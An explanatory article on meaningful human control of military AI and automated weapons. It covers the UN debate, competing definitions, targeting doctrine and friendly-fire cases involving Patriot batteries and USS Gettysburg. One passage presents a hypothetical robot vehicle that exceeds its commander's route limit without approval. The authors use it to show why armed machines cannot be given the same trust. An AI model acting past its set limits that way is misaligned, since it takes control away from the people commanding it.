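# The operational and ethical hazards of military AI that meaningful human control is meant to reduce

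## What human control means and which hazards it is meant to reduce

Meaningful human control is the principle that people should make the decisions to use force in war, and should have enough information, time and power for those decisions to be their own. The debate about it covers military uses of artificial intelligence (AI) and older kinds of automation, and concerns two kinds of system. Once someone activates it, an autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action. A decision-support system gathers data and proposes or ranks targets, but leaves the order to attack to a person. States broadly agree that people must keep some form of control, but they have disagreed about what that control consists of since the phrase appeared in 2013.

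### From a campaign paper to the United Nations

In 2011 the British Ministry of Defence published a doctrine note on unmanned aircraft. It described a drone that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who may then authorise an attack. According to the note, it would be "only a small technical step" from there to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensors, and this would be lawful provided the controlling system assessed the legal rules properly. Ministers meanwhile told Parliament that weapons would always be under human control. *Killer Robots* (2013), a short paper by the British campaign group Article 36, compared the two statements and called on the government to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks".

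The word "meaningful" matters because a person always sets some parameters for a machine's mission, and if that were enough, every weapon anyone has imagined would be under human control. Article 36 argued that operators and planners need information about the target area, why the system has suggested a particular object, the aims of the mission and the effects the weapon will have there. A person must start the attack by a positive action, and those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. These requirements apply to each attack. Someone who sends a machine on a series of attacks, each needing its own judgement of target and surroundings, does not meaningfully control them. Article 36 (2015) later wrote that a person who presses a button because a computer prompts them to is not exercising meaningful control.

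The idea of meaningful human control spread quickly. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, told the Human Rights Council that people should retain "meaningful control over weapons of war", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group*. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), credits the campaign group in that article's title with coining the phrase "meaningful human control". It also describes the phrase's use in talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty restricting particular kinds of arms. The group wrote briefing papers for the delegates who met in November 2013 and May 2014. At the May 2014 meeting, many states welcomed the concept as a basis for discussion, while others thought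 it needed more work.

In 2019 the expert group of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons affirmed eleven guiding principles, one of which is that humans must remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, records that the group left the type and degree of human involvement for "further clarification". The group has since moved to the wording "context-appropriate human judgement and control", according to *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026). The ICRC has kept the older phrase, as the title of its appeal *Autonomous weapons* (2026) shows. It issued the appeal in November 2026, the same month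 that a UN arms conference ended without a mandate for a treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

### Agreement on the words

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) attribute the success of the phrase "meaningful human control" to its "dialogue-facilitating constructive ambiguity". Diplomats can use the phrase without first agreeing on where automation ends and autonomy begins. UNIDIR saw no great harm in this ambiguity, since the law of war also forbids "unnecessary suffering" without defining it.

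Still, because the term "human control" is vague, two sides can both support it and disagree about what it requires. In the Commons debate preserved in Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013), a British minister repeated that weapons would always be under human control, then explained that a few defensive systems can run in automatic mode, with a person always involved in setting the parameters. Two months earlier, the campaigners, who also favoured human control, had given exactly this arrangement as an example of insufficient control.

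The United States has repeatedly rejected the phrase "meaningful human control". Its own policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer who wants the Pentagon to adopt meaningful human control as a standard, suspects that American officials have read "control" too narrowly, as manual operation of a weapon. DiNapoli sets out four definitions that different bodies offered between 2014 and 2017. The strictest, from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, requires a commander to have full awareness of the target area, think actively about the attack, have time to deliberate and be able to call the attack off quickly. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, asks for informed and conscious decisions, enough information to judge whether the attack is lawful, a tested weapon and a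 trained operator. The other two definitions, from Article 36 and the Red Cross, require the power to stop an attack once it has begun, but the Center's does not.

DiNapoli sides with the think tank on this point, because many states already use weapons that would fail the stricter requirement, and proposes that control is meaningful if a person can understand and shape the system's effects. This definition is broad enough to cover design choices made years before a battle. Defence ministries will find that breadth attractive, but campaigners will think it makes the standard too easy to meet. The dispute also depends on what is being controlled, a question UNIDIR raised at the start. It may be the weapon, its critical functions (acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets), or each individual attack, and a person can control the weapon without controlling each attack.

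### Where a machine enters the targeting cycle

American joint doctrine, as DiNapoli summarises it, divides targeting into a cycle of six steps. If a commander wants to cut off an enemy's supplies, for example, the first step is to state that aim. In target development, analysts look for the depots, bridges and convoys on which the supplies depend. In capabilities analysis, planners match each target with a suitable weapon. The commander then decides which targets to attack, forces carry out the attack, and analysts assess whether it worked, which may start the cycle again. For targets that turn up unexpectedly, crews use a compressed version: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess.

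Machines can be used at most of these steps, and they suit the early ones because those consist largely of sifting data. At Project Convergence, a US Army demonstration in 2020, a ground station called TITAN compiled data from various sources. A program called Prometheus used that data to recognise threats and generate coordinates, and a third system, FIRESTORM, paired the targets with weapons. Together they covered the path from raw data to a choice of weapon. Because none of them is itself a weapon, the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems does not apply to them, which DiNapoli regards as the chief gap in American policy.

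Autonomous weapons automate a later part of the targeting cycle. Their users know what kind of target the weapon will attack and roughly where, but when they activate it they do not know the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike. With a decision-support system, a person does see each target before the attack, but may know it only as the software presents it. People are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, so an officer may formally approve every target on a list without considering any of them.

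### In the loop, on the loop, and control before launch

Writers usually describe the human's role in relation to a decision "loop". Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, give the standard meanings. With a human in the loop, the machine performs its task for a while, then stops and waits for a person; in a weapon, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the machine continues by itself while a person watches, and a weapon attacks unless that person stops it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries with defensive human-on-the-loop systems, which protect bases and vehicles when an attack leaves too little time for a human response.

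People who are out of the loop during an attack can still control it in advance by setting the type of target, the area, the duration and the conditions for aborting before launch. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish, two researchers at the British defence laboratory, lists circumstances in which such prior control may be the only kind available. An enemy may jam communications, the response may have to come too fast for people to intervene, or there may be more machines than people can watch or more information than they can digest. Planners then have to foresee the legal and moral contingencies, since nobody will be there to deal with a surprise.

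DiNapoli would drop the term "loop" altogether. Whether a driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop or on it depends on whether the task is driving the car or keeping its distance, and military systems raise the same problem with higher stakes. The term also doesn't indicate the quality of human control. The operator of the US Army's C-RAM gun, which shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, is in the loop on paper because they authorise the engagement. But the time to decide is so short that a former operator described the job as just pressing a button, near the limit of what people can react to.

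### The rules of war

Three rules of international humanitarian law apply to every attack. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objects. A warship is a military object by nature, but a house is one only while enemy troops use it, so a crew that bombs it after the troops have left has hit a civilian home. Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the military advantage. An attacker who can kill one sentry only by destroying an occupied apartment block must not attack. Precautions require the people who plan and carry out attacks to do everything feasible to verify the target and limit the harm, and to stop if the facts change. If a full bus pulls up beside an ammunition truck that a crew is about to hit, the crew must reassess the attack.

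Boulanin and colleagues point out that civilian harm and military advantage are hard to quantify, and even harder to weigh against each other numerically. An autonomous weapon compares sensor data with a stored profile, but a match doesn't establish that the harm is acceptable. Anyone who made that judgement did so before launch, and between launch and strike, troops may leave a targeted house or a bus carrying civilians may arrive. The study therefore treats an attack as beginning when the user activates the weapon, since anything in the area that fits the profile is in danger from then on. The user's assumptions have to hold throughout the attack.

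Some of the experts at the 2019 workshop behind the study believed that engineers could one day overcome these difficulties. Others replied that the law addresses people, who would still have to make the judgments themselves however much the machines improved. Article 36 had taken the second view in 2013, arguing that rules of this kind get their force from people who could break them but choose to comply.

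### The hazards

The dangers that human control is supposed to reduce fall into two groups.

| Kind | Hazard | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | Misidentification | A system or its operator takes a person or object for something else, such as a friendly jet for a missile. |
| Operational | Speed beyond deliberation | The machine acts, or the operator has to approve, faster than anyone can think. |
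| Operational | Hidden system failure | A fault in the software or the controls misleads the crew while everything appears normal. |
| Operational | Loss of contact | Jamming or terrain cuts the link, and nobody can correct or recall the weapon. |
| Operational | Escalation | A false alarm or an automatic response starts or widens a fight that no leader chose. |
| Ethical | Killing without moral judgement | A person dies because data matched a profile, and nobody decided that this person should. |
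| Ethical | Loss of dignity | Those who use the weapon reduce human beings to data points. |
| Ethical | No one responsible | A machine causes a wrongful death for which no person can fairly answer. |
| Ethical | Weakened moral restraint | Operators feel that the machine made the decision, and hesitate less. |

Operational hazards matter even to an army without scruples, because a weapon that hits the wrong thing is a bad weapon. Hidden failure is perhaps the least familiar of these hazards, and DiNapoli gives an example from outside targeting. In August 2017 the American destroyer John S. McCain turned into the path of an oil tanker in the Singapore Strait, and ten sailors died. The Navy blamed the crew, but National Transportation Safety Board investigators found that the design of the ship's new touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. The mode the crew was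 using let another station take over the steering unilaterally. Steering passed to another station by accident, and although people were operating the system, they became confused about who had control.

The ethical hazards would remain even if the machine never missed. Heyns told a UN meeting in 2016 that people whom machines may choose to attack "become zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons". A soldier may spare an enemy whom the law allows them to kill. Boulanin and colleagues observe that engineers could program a weapon to hold fire at the sight of a white flag, but it would still lack the freedom to adapt to the particular case. They also apply to weapon operators the idea of a "moral buffer" from research on decision-support software, in which a user who sees the computer as a legitimate authority may shift responsibility onto it.

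Lewis (2018), in *AI and Autonomy in War*, a paper for the American research organisation CNA, judged that the commonly voiced fears carry a low real risk of civilian casualties or friendly fire, because armed forces use weapons within a larger process. Lewis compared the public debate's focus on minor risks to that of the oil company BP, whose chief executive made employees put lids on their coffee cups three years before the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded. Lewis took more seriously the risks in operations, testing and policy, and the risk that AI would make it harder to see why someone became a target. The reassurance about casualties has held up less well than this last warning, because it assumes that armed forces have time to carry out the larger process. Press reports cited by DiNapoli describe Israeli software in Gaza helping to produce targets faster than the air force could strike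 them.

### Three reasons and three levers

Boulanin and colleagues group the reasons for human control under law, ethics, and safe and effective operations. The legal reason is that legal rules bind people, who cannot apply them to effects they cannot foresee. The operational reason is that commanders want a weapon to do what they intended. The ethical reasons are of two kinds, which can conflict. People concerned with results favour whatever arrangement harms the fewest civilians, and would give a task to a machine that did it better. Others care about how the decision is made, and want a person to have reasoned about each use of force. Applied strictly, this second view would rule out almost all autonomous weapons, except perhaps those used against uninhabited military objects such as incoming missiles.

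People can control a weapon in three ways. They can limit the weapon itself by restricting the kinds of target it may attack, constraining its effects and fitting a way to switch it off. They can limit where and when they use it, for instance to a short period in a place without civilians. They can also watch the system during use and step in.

Each form of control can partly make up for weakness in the others. A ship's gun that fires only at incoming missiles, far from other traffic and for a few minutes, needs little supervision. If the same kind of weapon searches for vehicles in a town, no target profile is enough by itself, because what counts as a lawful target there changes from minute to minute. The study concludes that human supervision seems necessary in all but the most static and predictable settings.

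### Command instead of control

Hepworth and colleagues think control is the wrong requirement and propose "meaningful human command" instead, a term they credit to a 2023 paper by Devitt. They argue that an enemy will try to cut the links that supervision depends on, that a supervised machine loses the speed its owners bought it for, and that officers do not control capable human subordinates in this way either. Their model is mission command, a practice of Prussian origin in which the commander states the purpose and limits of an operation and subordinates work out how to achieve it.

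A fictional robot vehicle carrying a wounded soldier to hospital illustrates the proposal. The commander orders it to put concealment before speed, and to report with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle's message to the commander does not get through, and it takes the detour without approval, which arrives while it is on the way.

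The vehicle's behavior is sensible for an ambulance, but an armed vehicle that behaved the same way would exceed the limit its commander set and receive permission only afterward. Hepworth and colleagues accept that the mutual trust behind mission command does not extend to machines. That leaves people to exercise control mostly before launch, through the limits they set, and the quality of that control depends on how well they foresee what will happen.

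### Four questions to ask of any attack

The practical test of human control is whether a person had the information, time, competence and authority to change the outcome. The person needs information about the target, its surroundings and how the system arrived at its output, and enough time to take this in and act. Competence means having the training and understanding to predict what the machine will do. Authority includes the right to refuse and a working means of doing so. The test closely resembles six dimensions of control that a NATO research team drew up and Boardman and McNeish report, including freedom of choice, time to decide and the ability to predict the system's behaviour. These dimensions are matters of degree, so a case may only barely meet the test. Philosophers have approached control differently, through conditions they call tracking and tracing, which mainly concern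 responsibility.

A person has to meet all four conditions at once. The C-RAM operator has the authority to fire and presumably the training, but hardly any time. Diplomats at the UN talks speak of "nominal" human control when people are present but cannot affect the result. The danger is that these people take the blame for what they could not have prevented. For a weapon that flies on out of contact, the four conditions apply to whoever launched it, at the moment of launch, because nobody can change anything after that.

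## Friendly aircraft taken for missiles: Patriot batteries and USS Gettysburg

Air defence crews have worked with automatic targeting for longer than almost anyone else in the military. An incoming missile may leave them a minute or less to respond, so a computer tracks and classifies objects in the sky, and the crew either approves its conclusions or stands by to overrule them. The US Army has worked this way since 1984, when it fielded Patriot, a mobile system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station for the crew and eight launchers, according to *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an audit by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress. The computer classifies objects by how they fly, and the crew sees each one as a symbol on a screen.

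A Patriot operator is in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, has worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. He thinks the mode suited Safeguard well, but Patriot works much lower, in cluttered air where misidentification is more likely, and the Army initially told crews not to use it. They used it anyway in the Gulf War of 1991, because Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles came too fast for a person to take part in each step. The Army was pleased with the results and came to depend on the automatic mode. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew.

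### The loss of Tornado ZG710

Late on 22 March 2003, Greenwich time, a British Tornado jet was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The pilot had just begun to descend when a Patriot missile hit the aircraft at 17,938 feet, killing the pilot and navigator instantly. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry, which had access to the wreckage, the accident data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses.

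The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, heading straight for them. Their equipment sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but received no answer. The track now met every criterion for a hostile missile. The rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire in self-defence, and they did. They had followed their orders throughout, so the board had to look elsewhere for the causes.

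The misidentification began with the Patriot computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile. Programmers had made the definition very broad to cover the many models available worldwide, and a Tornado descending towards its base met it. The board thought the definition should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The IFF check failed on both the Patriot battery and the Tornado. IFF can run several modes in parallel. The battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft in Iraq used. Its equipment for Mode 4, which is encrypted, was working, but the Tornado's was not. Ground crew had tested the Tornado's Mode 4 before the engines started, and the navigator checked the switches at the proper times, yet the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the mission. The most likely explanation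 was a power supply failure of a kind that may not show up in the cockpit. The RAF had a procedure for aircraft flying with a failed IFF, but the crew could have followed it only if they knew theirs had failed. If the power failure disabled every mode, loading the Mode 1 codes might not have helped, though the board still held that their absence made the accident more likely.

The Patriot crew had little else to check the symbol against. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached battalion headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider airspace picture. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning only that the battery was working by itself. It thought that a better picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed. The planners who wrote the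 aircraft return routes had also not taken into account where the Patriot batteries were or what their missiles could reach.

The crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and taught them about generic threats but very little about false alarms. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives a much shorter decision time of less than ten seconds. That is long enough to do little more than read the screen, whereas in a minute the crew could perhaps have radioed the neighbouring battery, if their training had given them any reason to.

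Formally, the crew controlled the shot. They had the authority to hold fire and were fully trained by the Army's standard. But all their information came from the computer, and nobody had taught them to notice that they lacked an independent source.

### An order to get ready

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They had the batteries keep their computers in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley describes how this precaution led to the second loss.

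Electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, who supervised the batteries, ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But the computers were in automatic mode, and only the launchers' standby status had kept them from firing, so the first available launcher fired at the false track. The missile was a PAC-3, a newer type that switches on its own seeker as it nears the target and destroys it by collision. The seeker found no ballistic missile at the expected location and instead found a US Navy F/A-18, which the missile destroyed, killing the pilot.

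The commanders had added a human decision to the process, but the person who had to make it either did not know or did not remember what the machine would do next. This resembles the confusion over steering aboard the destroyer John S. McCain. The Army's board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it judged that there was enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this judgment was hindsight.

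The Air Force, which controls Patriot units in operations, then barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to get that approval. The order in effect took Patriot out of the war, though by luck Iraq had no more missiles for it to stop.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

Patriot batteries had so many chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile that the shootdowns look like more than bad luck. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the campaign and reported that batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight confirmed successes and one probable. No missile caused damage or loss of life among coalition forces. During the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000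 sorties, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

When the thing a detector looks for is that rare, even a very accurate detector will produce mostly false alarms. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the system mistakes one friendly sortie in 1,000 for a missile and never overlooks a real missile. It is then right about 99.9% of friendly flights. Over the campaign it raises 41 false alarms and 9 true ones, so 41 of its 50 alarms, or 82%, are wrong. If *p* is the chance of misreading a friendly sortie, the share of false alarms is

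41,000*p* ÷ (41,000*p* + 9)

For even half the alarms to be genuine, *p* has to fall to about one in 4,600.

The actual record was better than the illustration. Hawley reports that American Patriot units fired in 11 engagements, two of them (18%) against friendly aircraft. Two losses in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000. The comparison is rough, because engagements include only the alarms that were acted on, and crews may have dismissed others. The F/A-18 was also not exactly a misread flight, since the battery fired at a track that interference had created. Sorties also undercount the opportunities for error. The Defense Science Board estimated that, with some 60 batteries watching the same sky, Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a tiny error rate per observation was enough to kill someone.

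In the 11 engagements, all nine real targets were ballistic missiles. An American battery fired at a supposed anti-radiation missile only once, and it was the Tornado. Crews that fired after seeing the symbol for a ballistic missile were therefore right in nine of ten engagements, while the one crew that fired after seeing the symbol for an anti-radiation missile was wrong. One case proves little about the error rate, but crews clearly had less reason to trust the anti-radiation missile symbol, and their training encouraged them to trust both symbols heavily.

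In the illustration above, an operator who catches nine out of ten false alarms and still approves every shot at a real missile cuts the 41 errors to about 4, and the share of wrong shots from 82% to about 31%. To do that, the operator needs evidence the computer does not have, such as the air traffic plan or word from another unit. An operator who just looks at the symbol and agrees with it catches no false alarms, so the share stays at 82%. However, an operator who doubts too readily will eventually let a real missile through.

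IFF was supposed to provide such evidence. The task force found that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises before the war, and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. It also counted a third friendly-fire incident, in which an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

### The clock at Dhahran

Twelve years earlier, a Patriot battery had failed in the opposite way, by not firing at a real missile. Alpha Battery was defending the air base at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, on 25 February 1991 when a Scud struck an Army barracks there and killed 28 American soldiers. GAO auditors traced the failure to the way the battery's computer kept time.

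When the radar detects something that looks like a Scud, the computer uses the object's velocity and the time since the last detection to predict where it will be when the radar next looks. To reduce processing, the computer then analyzes only the radar signals from a small area around that point, called the range gate. If the object appears inside the gate, the computer confirms it as a Scud and keeps tracking it.

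Patriot's internal clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers. Before using the count in a prediction, the computer converted it to seconds by multiplying by one tenth. But one tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, and the computer's registers had room for only 24 binary digits. The auditors' figures imply a loss of about 0.000000095 seconds per tick, which adds up to about 0.34 seconds over the 3.6 million ticks in 100 hours.

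| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These distances imply a missile flying at about 2,000 metres per second. At the 3,750 miles per hour that GAO gives elsewhere for a Scud, the last distance would be closer to 575 metres. The difference does not affect the conclusion, because the system loses its target once the gate has shifted by 50%, which takes about 20 hours, and Alpha Battery had been running for over 100.

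The computer searched the wrong patch of sky and ignored the signals from the right one, so there was no track to engage and presumably no sign on the screen that anything was missing. A crew member with the power to approve or veto every shot would have had no shot to decide on. The one useful clue was how long the battery had been switched on. Restarting it took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero, but nobody had told the crew to do it.

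Staff at the Patriot Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama, could have warned the operators. On 11 February they received Israeli data showing that the gate shifted by 20% after eight hours. They assumed that other users did not run their batteries for so long, and did not work out when tracking would fail, although simple proportion gives 20 hours. They released corrected software on 16 February. Five days later they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not specify a number of hours. The software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. The Israelis had found the fault with portable data recorders, which American commanders had declined to use because they feared the recorders would shut the system down.

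Patriot's designers expected it to face aircraft in Europe and move every few hours, so the error would have had little chance to build up. Human control could have prevented the deaths at Dhahran only if engineers and staff officers had exercised it in the two weeks before the Scud arrived.

### More control for the operator

The official remedies for the 2003 shootdowns called for improving both equipment and crews. The head of RAF Strike Command wanted every aircraft to complete an IFF exchange with a control authority after take-off, and wanted the Tornado's cockpit warning to signal every type of IFF failure. The British board asked for closer coordination between airspace planners and users. The Defense Science Board task force recommended repairing Mode 4, sharing information better among air defence systems, and setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft. Its main advice on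 Patriot itself was "more operator involvement and control", supported by new software, displays and training. The task force thought the largely automatic protocol, which had suited heavy missile attacks, was a poor match for airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

Hawley agreed with the advice but doubted that people could carry it out. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss in Texas, had asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that automation takes away the routine work and leaves a person to watch, which people do badly when nothing happens for hours. Because the system is nearly always right, checking it seems a waste of effort, so they check less. They also get no practice in judging tracks themselves, so the skill fades. The machine goes wrong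 in odd and ambiguous cases, and correcting it there takes more expertise than running an older, manual system did. Simulators help to a degree, but it is difficult to train people for the extreme situations in which their intervention matters.

On this view, the more reliable the system is, the less able its supervisor is to catch its rare mistakes. Hawley concluded that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, and that he was no longer sure what adequate training would be. American rules had long required "positive human control" of such systems, but nobody had clearly defined the term, and in his experience developers and users considered the requirement met if anyone at all was at the console.

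The Army had made the problem worse. Operational tests before 2003 had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. Hawley found that developers had not fully corrected this, and that the information had not reached the people who trained the crews. After the Gulf War, the Army had put less experienced people at the controls and given them less training. Its board of inquiry criticised the emphasis on "rote drills" over judgement. Crews that have mastered their drills tend to believe they are ready for combat, even though the drills don't cover a friendly jet that looks like a missile.

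Two shootdowns are narrow evidence for so general an argument, and Hawley was hardly a neutral observer, having warned the Army about automatic operation in a 1992 paper. The Army's experience after 2003 is better evidence. In 2006 it tested new Patriot software, written partly to prevent such accidents, and a larger command post meant to give decision-makers a fuller picture. Simulated friendly-fire shootdowns, and the conditions that cause them, were still "all-too-frequent", and many of the same human errors recurred. By 2017 the Army had accepted that the system could be wrong, had added oversight to firing decisions and was teaching crews how to question a classification. But it had not made the training much longer, and it still reassigned operators before they became truly proficient. When tests departed from the script, crews still made the kinds of mistakes seen in 2003.

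Hawley did not oppose automation. If dozens of ballistic missiles arrive at once, a crew that insists on approving each shot will be overwhelmed, and a crew that distrusts its system too much is also dangerous. He recommended that crews learn from experience when to trust the system, and train on hard cases until they understand how it reaches its conclusions.

In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts reach a similar diagnosis from outside the armed forces. The two international relations scholars, who favour a treaty on autonomous weapons, catalogued 28 air defence systems from around the world and examined in detail four that had been involved in the destruction of civilian or friendly aircraft. They argue that as machines took over more tasks, operators went from active control to passive supervision, leaving them with roles that are "minimal but impossibly complex".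 Operators have real control over a particular attack only if they understand how the system makes its targeting decisions, where it is weak, and what is happening outside, and can scrutinise its output instead of over-trusting it and call off the attack. Bode and Watts consider rigorous training necessary but do not expect it to solve the problem.

The cases Bode and Watts examine in detail are all failures, so they cannot show how often supervision works. Their political argument does not depend on that frequency. They argue that decades of air defence practice have quietly set a low standard for what counts as human control, and that this standard may undercut whatever the UN talks agree on. They are responding to diplomats, who usually treat air defence as the unproblematic kind of automation because it operates within strict limits. The British minister's assurance to Parliament in 2013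 relied on the same kind of low standard.

### People decide, and fire anyway

The larger command post in the Army's 2006 test resembled the combat information centre of a Navy cruiser, where a whole team assembles the air picture for the captain. On the night of 21 to 22 December 2024, one such cruiser, USS Gettysburg, fired at two F/A-18 Super Hornets from the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for Truman's group in the Red Sea, where Yemen's Houthi movement had been attacking ships for more than a year. The ship's Aegis system gathers information from radars and datalinks and controls the weapons, but the captain decided to fire. The incident is therefore a fair test of whether more human involvement would fix what went wrong with Patriot.

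The Navy released its investigation in December 2025, with many passages blacked out. Much of what it describes happened long before anyone fired. Gettysburg had sailed with the carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days. The Navy had cut the group's planned ten-day exercise to two days for lack of a refuelling ship, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). Nobody from the cruiser helped plan the air strikes on Yemen that the group launched that evening, and members of the cruiser's watch team did not understand when the aircraft would leave or how they would return.

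Link 16, the datalink through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had also been failing for weeks, as had the cruiser's IFF. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that crew members had not properly reported these faults up the chain of command, and that those on watch during the shootdown did not know the IFF was not working.

Air Force Times gives the fullest timeline, in Greenwich time. The strike aircraft launched at about 5 p.m. Link 16 went down at about 6 p.m. and came back just after 9. The Houthis retaliated sooner than the Americans had expected, and commanders reassigned some of the jets to hunt drones and missiles. The reassignment surprised the cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors with concerns. As the jets returned, some radio messages went unacknowledged. The watch on Gettysburg was changing over,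 and a helicopter was landing on the ship, which required the crew to reduce the main radar's coverage. A radar aircraft overhead also had a fault. People aboard the cruiser believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed.

Two Super Hornets returning to the carrier appeared on the screens as "unknown", and the team took them for anti-ship cruise missiles. Between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. Gettysburg fired two missiles. The crew of the first jet, which had been refuelling other aircraft, watched one missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit. The pilot of the second jet lit the afterburners, and the other missile passed about 100 feet away. The cruiser had also targeted a third jet but did not fire on it. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report.

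The group shot down two real cruise missiles and two drones in the same attack, according to an American official quoted in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*. It also mistook two friendly jets for cruise missiles. These numbers are too small to yield a rate, but the base-rate problem clearly remained when people took over the identification.

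Investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" (quoted in Task & Purpose) and found that people at several levels could have prevented it. They wrote that the decision was wrong given all the information available to him, but that he had lost track of the situation and his team could not help him regain it. They also faulted people throughout the chain of command for missing warning signs, failing to speak up and relying too heavily on information from the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the Navy's own summary, lists too little training together, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion in the group, but omits the broken equipment. Vice Admiral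 George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted some of the responsibility for failing to recognise how much risk had built up. Another officer replaced Hodges in January 2025, and the Navy has declined to say what discipline anyone received.

In 2003 the Patriot crew accepted a wrong label from the computer, whereas Gettysburg's equipment supplied no label and people assumed the jets were what they expected to see. A rule that a human must approve every attack would have changed nothing on the cruiser, where it was already in effect. Better judgement might well have saved the jets, since the investigators thought the information needed to prevent the shot existed. But getting it to the captain in time depended on joint training, working datalinks and colleagues willing to object, and all of these had failed well before he had to decide.

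The Navy had made a far deadlier mistake on 3 July 1988, when USS Vincennes, another Aegis cruiser, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew mistook the Airbus for an F-14 fighter. The ship's system correctly recorded that the plane was climbing, but frightened crew members misread the data and reported that it was descending towards them. Hawley lists the disaster among several widely discussed accidents that the Army's assessments of Patriot never mentioned. TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* found the Gettysburg incident more puzzling because Gettysburg's sensors and networks were so much better than those of Vincennes.

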